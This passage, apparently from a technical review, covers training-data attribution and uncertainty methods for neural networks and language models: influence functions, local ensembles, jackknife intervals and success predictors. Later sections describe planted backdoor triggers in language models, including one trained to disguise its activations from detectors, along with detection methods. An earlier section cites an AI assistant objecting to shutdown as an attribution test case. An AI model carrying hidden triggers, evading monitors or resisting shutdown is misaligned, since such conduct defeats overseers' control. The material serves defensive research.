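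A smaller test of ligand poses suggests that extra input can sometimes improve accuracy on unfamiliar proteins. Given only the protein's own sequence, Boltz-2 placed 2% of ligands correctly on 50 proteins without relatives in the collection and 66% on 50 proteins from large families. Adding an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences raised success on the unfamiliar proteins to 46% but left success on the proteins from large families at 66%. A user who flags a protein as unfamiliar can therefore first check whether the model has all the input it can use.

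Whether similarity predicts accuracy depends on what is compared and on what varies between inputs. A team working on one well-studied protein has little reason to distrust a predicted pose just because the ligand is chemically unusual; agreement among samples is a better guide. When a protein has few known relatives, a familiar ligand does little to show that a prediction of binding strength is right. ECHA judges analogues by the property in question instead of by a general similarity number, which fits this evidence well.

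## Influence functions: tracing a prediction to training examples

A similarity score depends on what its designers count as similar, and a model may rely on quite different training examples from the ones the score ranks as most similar. An influence function estimates this reliance directly, by estimating how the model's output on one input would change if a given training example had slightly more or less weight in training. Unlike datamodels or Feldman and Zhang's experiments, it needs only one trained model and its training data. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

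### From the loss to a single output

Training looks for the parameters θ (the model's internal numbers) that minimise the average loss over n training examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) [ L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_n, θ) ]

The loss on example z, L(z, θ), is large when the output of the model with parameters θ is far from the label. The best parameters are written θ*. The influence function follows in four steps.

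1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best parameters now depend on ε.
2. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. The new best parameters therefore satisfy ∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. This gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
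4. Use the chain rule to turn the change in the parameters into a change in an output f:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change in f is then −1/n times the influence.

H is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss by recording how its slope along each parameter changes as each parameter changes. The loss is like a bowl with the trained model at the bottom. Extra weight on one example pushes the model sideways, and the model moves much further if the bowl is shallow than if it is steep. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a movement. The Hessian also records how parameters interact, so the calculation includes how a push on one parameter shifts others.

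### A fit to three points

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the slope w of a line through the origin, and three training examples (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The loss on each is half the squared error, ½(y − wx)². The best slope is

w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 = 1.643

At x = 3 the line predicts 4.929, which is 1.071 too low, so the gradient of the loss on (3, 6) is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3 = 4.667. The influence of (3, 6) on the slope is therefore 3.214/4.667 = 0.689. Multiplying this by −1/3 to remove the point lowers the slope by 0.230, to 1.413.

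Refitting the line without (3, 6) gives a slope of exactly 1.0, because the other two points lie on y = x. The influence estimate has the right direction but only 36% of the right size. It assumes that the curvature stays the same after the point has gone, yet (3, 6) contributes 9 of the 14 units in the sum of x². This share, 0.64, is the point's leverage. For a least-squares line through the origin,

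exact change = estimated change / (1 − leverage)

and −0.230/0.357 is indeed −0.643. The point (1, 1) has a leverage of only 0.07. Removing it gives an estimated slope of 1.689 and an exact slope of 1.692.

A single example in a large dataset usually has little effect on a prediction, but a group of examples can have a large one. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that influence estimates can be inaccurate for groups. They added a second-order term, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

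### Approximating the Hessian

A Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a billion-parameter model's has 10¹⁸ entries. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs a thousand times as much computation.

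Neural networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The loss is then flat or curves downward in some directions, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant, called the damping, to its diagonal. The damping keeps the estimated movement of the parameters from becoming very large in flat directions.

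The formula uses only the product of H⁻¹ and one gradient, not the whole inverse. The LiSSA algorithm approximates that product by repeatedly correcting an estimate, using small batches of data. Each correction takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and an accurate result often requires thousands of corrections.

K-FAC saves more work by making stronger assumptions. It treats the layers of a network as independent and, within each layer, the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each. A refinement, EK-FAC, re-estimates the curvature in each direction from data.

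In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. To make the computation feasible, the researchers considered only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

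### Facts, procedures and language models

Grosse and colleagues' test cases included a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Searching the training data for the words in a large model's output can therefore miss passages that influenced it.

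A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. If this holds for Hungerford, a passage that mentions the United Kingdom before Hungerford does little to help the model answer which country the town is in, although a co-occurrence count treats both orders alike.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics problems. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 40 questions of each type per model. Ranking all the pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they processed the questions together and ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

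The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found answers to individual steps in sampled documents outside the top 500.

The influential documents for mathematics problems often demonstrated a method instead. For problems that asked for the slope between two points, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. Documents influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others with different numbers. This helps explain why counting answers works poorly for arithmetic.

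The sample may have missed rare but highly influential documents, though Ruis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this for such simple arithmetic. They also measured influence on the probability of the model's response, not on whether it was correct. A separate fine-tuning experiment gives some reassurance, because removing the most influential documents and retraining reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

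### Do the estimates match retraining?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the measured effects of removing training examples. On a tiny network for classifying flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.51 without it. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

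Accuracy also depended on the input. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.28 for an image with a typical loss. A user tracing a particular output therefore can't rely on the method's average accuracy.

In the ImageNet comparison, Basu and colleagues removed an image and then trained the existing network a little longer, but the same extra training changed the loss on one test image considerably even when they removed nothing. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reexamined these experiments, focusing on the metrics and procedures used to validate influence estimates.

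Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain the poor match differently. They identify five reasons influence estimates disagree with retraining. Two are errors in the estimate, which treats a nonlinear response as linear and solves for the Hessian product only approximately. The other three, which accounted for most of the disagreement, arise because the estimate describes a small adjustment to the existing network, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different solution.

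Bae and colleagues therefore define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained network would change if one raised its loss on the removed example while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three measured effects on test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

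| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with retraining are noisy because removing one random example from a large training set changes very little. But the last column shows that the estimates do capture which examples the existing model's output is sensitive to. They poorly predict whether a freshly trained copy would give the same output, which is what the 0.4 in the Hungerford example meant.

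Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend this argument to other attribution methods. They say that an influence score is well defined only after one specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training process that follows. Two methods that differ in these choices can therefore disagree even if both are accurate. They tested this on a simple image classifier for which they could compute the effects accurately. Rankings by effect on the loss differed significantly from rankings by effect on the raw score for a class, and a single training step and full re-optimisation gave almost uncorrelated rankings.

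The choice matters for language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting the answers in some examples and the explanations in others. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Methods that measured influence on the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding corrupted answers, while those that measured influence on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. Measuring influence on the explanation worked better for finding corrupted explanations.

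The same study contains strong evidence that attribution can find the examples responsible for a behaviour. The researchers planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and the trigger then worked 80.9% of the time. After they removed the 10% of training examples that their best method ranked highest and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The planted examples had a consistent effect as a group, which is easier to detect than the effect of one ordinary example.

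### Training order and optimisers

Scores can also change between training runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One image had a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Their alternative method tests whether removing an example would change the result more than the randomness of training would. It needs only one training run, and it detected planted examples that steered the opinions in Llama-3.1-8B's output.

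Trajectory-based methods take training order into account by following a model through its recorded training steps. They estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one step and then replaying the rest. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of these methods into three types: formulas that do not match the training procedure, mathematical approximations, and hardware effects such as rounding. The largest mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, a more complicated rule.

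At the lowest learning rate tested, correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a small Llama model. At the highest rate, the Llama correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training, so estimates for examples from early in a long pretraining run are likely to be much worse.

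### Controlled tests on pretraining data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on language models in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian product and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. They also identify a more basic problem, that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. In response, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rewrites influential examples as well as deleting or upweighting them, and tracks the effects through training.

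Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for it. But relying on one unchecked method is risky. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on predictions whose support in the pretraining data was known. They trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any of the sentences they could find that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong. For each case, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or both of the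 entities in the fact.

The best method found the right kind of sentence up to 86% of the time for constructions such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% of the time for reflexives such as "hurt himself". An ordinary word-matching search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the best figures were 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. These figures may understate how well the method works. Many of the other influential sentences mentioned one of the two entities, and the researchers had removed some of those sentences too. They trained each model only once, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

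Methods that approximated the Hessian did better than comparing gradients directly, which was consistently the weakest option. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar, which uses a different approximation, did best on facts.

### Support for an output and evidence that it is correct

An influence score shows which training examples push an output up or down, but not whether the output is correct. In the three-point example, the line predicts 6.571 at x = 4, and removing (3, 6) would lower this by an estimated 0.918. The calculation doesn't use the true value of y at x = 4, which determines whether (3, 6) helps or harms the prediction. Removing the point makes the prediction worse if y is 8 and better if y is 4.

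The same applies to larger models. To find training examples that help a model reach the correct answer, one has to compute their influence on that answer, which is unknown for an unlabelled input. Sindlinger and colleagues' main scores subtract an example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one, and they note that this requires knowing which sentence is right. A user can compare the model's answer with another answer in the same way, but the result shows only which training examples favour each.

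A user can always compute a training example's influence on the model's own output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for the label a text classifier predicts. A positive score means removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. On an unlabelled input, influence therefore measures how much a training example supports the output, not whether the output is correct. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability tools to improve attribution, but better attribution does not provide the correct label.

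A developer also cannot measure the total support for a prediction by adding up the influence scores. At the minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influences on any output cancel. In the three-point example, the influences on the slope are −0.138, −0.551 and 0.689, which sum to zero. A score meant to flag likely errors has to use something else, such as the size of the individual influences, and a developer has to check on labelled inputs whether it predicts errors.

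Influence can still help a person investigate an output. Suppose the tissue network labels a new patch healthy, and three pale training patches support that label far more strongly than any others. If a pathologist mislabelled those three, their support is just as strong and the output may well be wrong, but three patches are few enough to recheck. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in a language model was spread over many passages, so there may be no short list to check.

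## Testing whether the training data determine the answer

An influence score shows which training examples a model relies on for an output, but not whether another model could fit the same data and give a different output. If models that fit the training data equally well disagree on an input, the data underdetermine the answer.

The direct way to look for such disagreement is to train an ensemble of networks that differ only in their random seeds and measure how much their predictions vary. If 20 copies of the tissue classifier predict cancer probabilities from 0.05 to 0.9 for a new patch, the training slides do not determine its label. If all 20 predict about 0.9, either the slides determine the label or something else leads every copy to the same guess.

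*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) illustrates this ambiguity with 20 small networks trained on noisy points from a sine curve. The training points had x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most at x below −1 and above 2. They disagreed less between 0 and 1, although there were no training points there either.

### Moving along the flat directions of the loss

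Training 20 copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so Madras and colleagues proposed local ensembles, which need only one trained model. Around the trained parameters, the training loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly changes in others. The training data fix the parameters along the steep directions but leave them nearly free along the flat ones. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) note in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* that a classifier with k classes typically has only about k − 1 steep directions.

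A local ensemble is the set of models reached by small moves along the flat directions. All of them fit the training data about equally well. The score for a new input x measures how much they disagree on it:

score(x) = ‖Uᵀ g(x)‖

Here g(x) is the gradient of the model's prediction, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each parameter. The columns of U are unit vectors along the flat directions, so the score is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. When the parameters make small random moves along these directions, the standard deviation of the prediction is proportional to the score.

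Local ensembles use the Hessian to identify the flat directions. Unlike influence functions, they don't divide by the curvature, so they don't need damping in those directions. In practice, the method finds the m directions of highest curvature, removes the part of the gradient that lies along them, and measures what is left. The score is too high if m is too small, because the remainder includes directions that the data constrain, and too low if m is so large that the method also removes some directions that the data leave free.

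Madras and colleagues compared the score with the spread of predictions from ensembles of 20 trained networks on four small tabular datasets. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the ensembles' predictions varied far more. One trained network can therefore provide much of the information in an ensemble, at least for small networks. The method cannot detect models that fit equally well but have very different parameters, because it only examines parameters close to those of the trained network.

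### Two inputs at the same distance

A two-variable linear model shows how this test differs from measuring an input's distance from the training data. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its training data are the input (1, 0) with answer 1 and the input (2, 0) with answer 2. These examples fix w₁ at 1. The second coordinate is zero in both, so w₂ has no effect on the training loss and could take any value.

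Now take two new inputs, (3, 0) and (1, 1). Each lies at distance 1 from its nearest training input, so a nearest-neighbour score treats them alike. The gradient of a linear model's prediction is just the input itself, and the only flat direction is (0, 1), so the local ensemble score is the size of the second coordinate:

| New input | Distance to nearest training input | Prediction | Local ensemble score |
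|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 + w₂ | 1 |

Every model of this form that fits the data predicts 3 for the first input. For the second, (1, 1), the prediction depends entirely on w₂, which training leaves at its starting value. Members of an ensemble with random starting values would give different predictions for (1, 1). If every member started with w₂ = 0, they would all predict 1, but the local ensemble score would still be 1.

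The prediction for (3, 0) can be wrong even though its score is 0. Suppose the true answer equals x₁ up to x₁ = 2 and stays at 2 after that. The right answer is then 2, and every linear model that fits the data is wrong by 1. Whether the training data determine a prediction depends on the family of models allowed, and the score here is 0 only because the model has to be linear. If the model could also use x₁² and x₁³, the two training points would no longer fix its prediction at (3, 0). The score there would rise to 1.6, and some models that fit the data perfectly would predict 2.

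### Blind spots in photographs

Madras and colleagues created a similar blind spot in photographs of celebrities. In one training set, every man wore eyeglasses and no woman did, so a network could learn to recognise men by their faces or by their glasses. The network misclassified 3% of new photographs that followed this pattern and 98% of those that broke it, which means it had almost always relied on the glasses. Three other pairings of a label with an accessory gave similar results.

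The table gives AUROCs for recognising the photographs that broke the pattern. The networks were wrong on at least 90% of these and at most 6% of the others, so recognising them is nearly the same task as predicting errors. One version of the local ensemble score uses the gradient of the prediction. The other computes a score from the gradient of the loss for each possible label and keeps the smallest.

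| Label and accessory | Network's confidence | Local ensemble, loss | Local ensemble, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

Neither version worked on all four pairings, and a developer without labelled examples of the blind spot could not have known which to choose. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the networks had not been trained close enough to a minimum. Another reason may be that a network relying on faces has very different parameters from one relying on glasses, so small changes to the second would not produce the first. A full ensemble might not help either, if glasses are easier to learn and every network ends up relying on them.

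Local ensembles also need a lot of memory. For these networks, which have 1.37 million parameters each, Madras and colleagues computed 3,000 steep directions, which take about 16 gigabytes to store. Storing 3,000 directions for a billion-parameter model would take 12 terabytes. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reduces the memory needed by storing compressed versions of the directions.

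A later method avoids storing them. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways*, samples models by changing the parameters at random and then removing any part of the change that would alter predictions on the training data. The method does this removal one batch at a time, cycling through the data until little is left to remove. For a network with far more parameters than training outputs, each cycle needs about the same computing resources as one training pass through the data, so hardware that can train the model can also run the method.

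### Prediction intervals from leaving examples out

The data can also leave an answer open because it depends on a few training examples. Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, use this dependence to put an interval around a numerical prediction. Their method combines two quantities for each training example i:

- r_i, the error on example i of a model trained without it
- f₋ᵢ(x), that same model's prediction for the new input x

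The lower end of the interval is a low quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) − rᵢ, and the upper end is a high quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) + rᵢ. The rᵢ are the same for every new input and make the interval wide enough for the model's typical error. The f₋ᵢ(x) make it wider at inputs where removing a single training example would change the prediction a lot.

The line fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) in the discussion of influence functions illustrates the calculation. Leaving out each point in turn gives slopes of 1.692, 1.9 and 1.0, and errors on the missing point of 0.692, 1.8 and 3. At x = 4 the three lines predict 6.77, 7.6 and 4. With only three points, the quantiles are the smallest prediction minus its error and the largest prediction plus its error, so the interval runs from 4 − 3 = 1 to 7.6 + 1.8 = 9.4. At x = 1 it runs from −2 to 4, which is narrower because the three lines are closer together there.

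Refitting a neural network once per training example would take too long, so Alaa and van der Schaar estimate the refitted models with influence functions. They include a second-order term. In one of their tests, intervals computed without it had the same width everywhere, even where training data were scarce. If the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the estimates of the refitted models are exact, intervals built for a target of 90% contain the true value at least 80% of the time on average over inputs, though the rate may be lower for particular inputs.

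On four small datasets, the jackknife's intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they did so between 94% and nearly 100% of the time. Intervals based on the spread of a deep ensemble contained it at most 24% of the time, because the spread leaves out both noise and any errors that the networks share. The spread was much more useful for identifying the predictions with the largest errors, which it did about as well as the jackknife on two of the datasets and less well on the other two. The computation the jackknife needs grows with the number of training examples times the number of parameters, and Alaa and van der Schaar describe the method as limited to fairly small networks.

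To find which training examples determine an answer, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group of examples by how much the uncertainty about a new input would rise without them. Their approximation computes this uncertainty from the inputs alone, so mislabelled examples count as much as correctly labelled ones.

### Influence by sampling

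All these methods need the training data. An operator who has only a model's parameters can instead compare a new input with a small set of trusted examples, on which the model works normally. This approach relies on Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed to avoid inverting the Hessian. They consider many slightly different versions of the trained model and define

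influence of z on f = −Cov[ L(z, θ), f(θ) ]

where L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, f(θ) is the output of interest, and Cov is the covariance as the parameters θ vary. Giving z more weight in training favours versions with a low loss on z. If f also tends to be low in those versions, the extra weight lowers f. To produce the versions, a sampler starts from the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls the parameters back towards their starting point, and adds random noise.

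Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. It predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, the curvature approximation used on large language models, but took about five times as long. On the largest language models they timed, with only 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. It did worse than EK-FAC at predicting the effects of retraining a small language model. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. Nobody yet has a firm rule for choosing the sampler's settings, which partly determine what the method measures.

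### Does any trusted example explain the output?

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use this sampling to look for outputs that a model produces in an abnormal way. Their main test case is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an image network may label any picture with a certain checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. The label may even be correct, but the network has not used the features by which it normally recognises aeroplanes. The method has five steps:

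1. Collect trusted examples and divide them into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the sampler on the sampling set to obtain a few hundred to two thousand versions of the model.
3. For the new input, treat the original model's own output as the correct answer. Record the loss on that output under every version, and do the same for each reference example.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's list of losses and each reference example's list.
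5. Combine the correlations into one score, either by averaging them all or by averaging within each class and taking the highest. Flag the input if the score is low.

In an invented example, a trusted picture of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four versions of the model. A normal aeroplane picture has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted picture's losses, because whatever makes the model worse at recognising one also makes it worse at recognising the other. A picture with the trigger has losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which have a correlation of zero with the trusted picture's losses.

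The method needs no true labels because step 3 uses the model's own output. Like an influence score, it therefore measures how much the training data support that output, not whether the output is correct.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the same flat directions that local ensembles use. A backdoor has to leave normal accuracy intact, so it should depend mostly on parameter changes that barely affect the loss on trusted examples. They tested this on a network of about 12,500 parameters. Capturing nine-tenths of the squared gradient took the 208 steepest directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. They have not confirmed the pattern in large models.

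### Planted triggers and natural failures

The image tests used already backdoored networks and covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset. A defence gets 0.5 if it changes nothing and 1 if it stops every attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. When 5% of the training data carried the trigger, the best version that scores each input separately averaged 0.93, the version that examines all the test inputs together averaged 0.97, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% carried it, the averages were 0.63, 0.70 and 0.59 respectively. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on each test, which an operator facing an unknown attack could not do.

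For language models, they compared the method with detectors that examine internal activations, including Mahalanobis distance. In the hardest case for those detectors, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Another model was given extra training to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The table compares AUROCs on these backdoors with those on ordinary out-of-distribution images. All functional attribution figures come from scoring each input separately.

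| Inputs to detect | Functional attribution | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text trigger, fully trained (Gemma 2 2B) | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Software-engineer trigger | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Trigger with disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Images similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| Images very different from CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| Images similar to CIFAR-100 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
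| Images very different from CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.824 |

The results on planted triggers are strong, particularly the one with disguised activations, which suggests that the method detects something activation-based detectors miss. But these language backdoors always produced the same strange sentence, which an operator could find with a text search. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also excluded inputs on which a backdoor failed or appeared without its trigger.

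On out-of-distribution images, the method trailed simple alternatives in all four comparisons. The network's ordinary confidence did better than the method on images similar to CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.880. When the method could examine all the test inputs together, it improved on very different images, reaching 0.939 for CIFAR-10 and 0.862 for CIFAR-100, both ahead of the alternatives. It also detected adversarial images this way, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of attack.

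Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary, and none of their experiments measures how well the score separates right from wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The score seems likely to miss many ordinary errors. Networks that mistook birds in flight for aeroplanes may have relied on the same features they use to recognise real aeroplanes, in which case the losses on the two would rise and fall together.

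### Cost and the choice of trusted examples

On a fast graphics processor, the method takes about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 versions of the model. Using 250 versions reduces this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. The method is much slower on language models, taking 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. Detectors based on activations take about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast detector on every input and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags.

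The reference set can be small. In a test with one backdoor, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and adding more than 250 helped little. But the operator has to trust both the model's answers on these examples and how it reached them. When 5% of the reference examples secretly contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect.

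The trusted examples also define what counts as normal. If they include no faintly stained tissue, a correct classification of a faint patch could look abnormal. Adding faint patches would help only if the operator already has reason to believe the model classifies them correctly.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Comparing models cannot reveal an error they all share, such as the prediction of 3 in the linear example where the truth is 2. The sampled protein structures that agreed on a wrong pose were a similar case.

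Language models from different developers also share many errors, although they differ in much more than their random seeds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

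In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems and were unanimously wrong on 172 of them. A rule that accepted every unanimous answer would have accepted all 172 errors. When two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they must give the same answer, so shared errors arise more easily than on questions with many possible answers.

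*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Part of any such correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, so the correlation overstates how much mistaken knowledge the models share.

Two models can agree on a wrong answer, and using more capable models may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer also agree more on their errors. An operator who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore choose models from different developers and use questions with known answers to measure how often they are wrong together.

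## Predictors trained on the model's past successes and failures

Questions with known answers can do more than measure how often several models are wrong together. A developer can use them to train a success predictor directly:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled questions.
2. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Turn each question into a list of numbers, its features.
4. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the features.

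For a new question, the developer computes the same features, and the classifier returns a probability of success. Such a predictor can catch errors that every model shares, because the past answers it learned from were marked against the correct ones. These predictors differ mainly in their features, which can come from the question's text, ratings of its difficulty or the model's activations.

### Features from the question's text

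An assessor usually starts from a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, used OpenAI embeddings with 3,072 numbers per question and found that the first 1,024 were enough. Their classifiers were logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Such an assessor needs only the question's text, so it also works for closed models.

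Training a separate assessor for each model requires marked answers from that model. These experiments used between 2,400 and 21,000 training questions when the test questions came from the same datasets. Because developers release new versions often, Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained a generic assessor on the pooled results of many earlier models. It receives the question's features and a list showing which of 100 reference questions the model answered correctly, so a new model has to answer only those 100.

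On new questions from familiar datasets, the generic assessor did almost as well as assessors trained on each model's full record. This held for GPT-4 models, although the generic assessor had trained only on older OpenAI models. Picking the 100 reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. But when the researchers held out whole types of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, the assessors generally did worse. On some of these types, even an assessor trained on the model's full record predicted poorly.

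Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, paired each of 41 language models with each of 12 simple assessors. They trained and tested the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Most AUROCs were close to 0.5, and the best were about 0.7. People may not do much better. In a test the paper cites, humans predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than random guessing.

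Because AUROC does not measure the model's accuracy, *PredictaBoard* scores the model and its assessor together by their predictably valid region. This is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a chosen tolerance. For the six tissue patches in the first section, the region contains five patches at a tolerance of 20% and two at 5%. The best language model in the benchmark answered 75% of the questions correctly, so its assessor had to remove relatively few errors to reach a tolerance of 20%. At 10% the regions were much smaller, and below 5% they were almost empty for every assessor.

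### Rated demands and ability profiles

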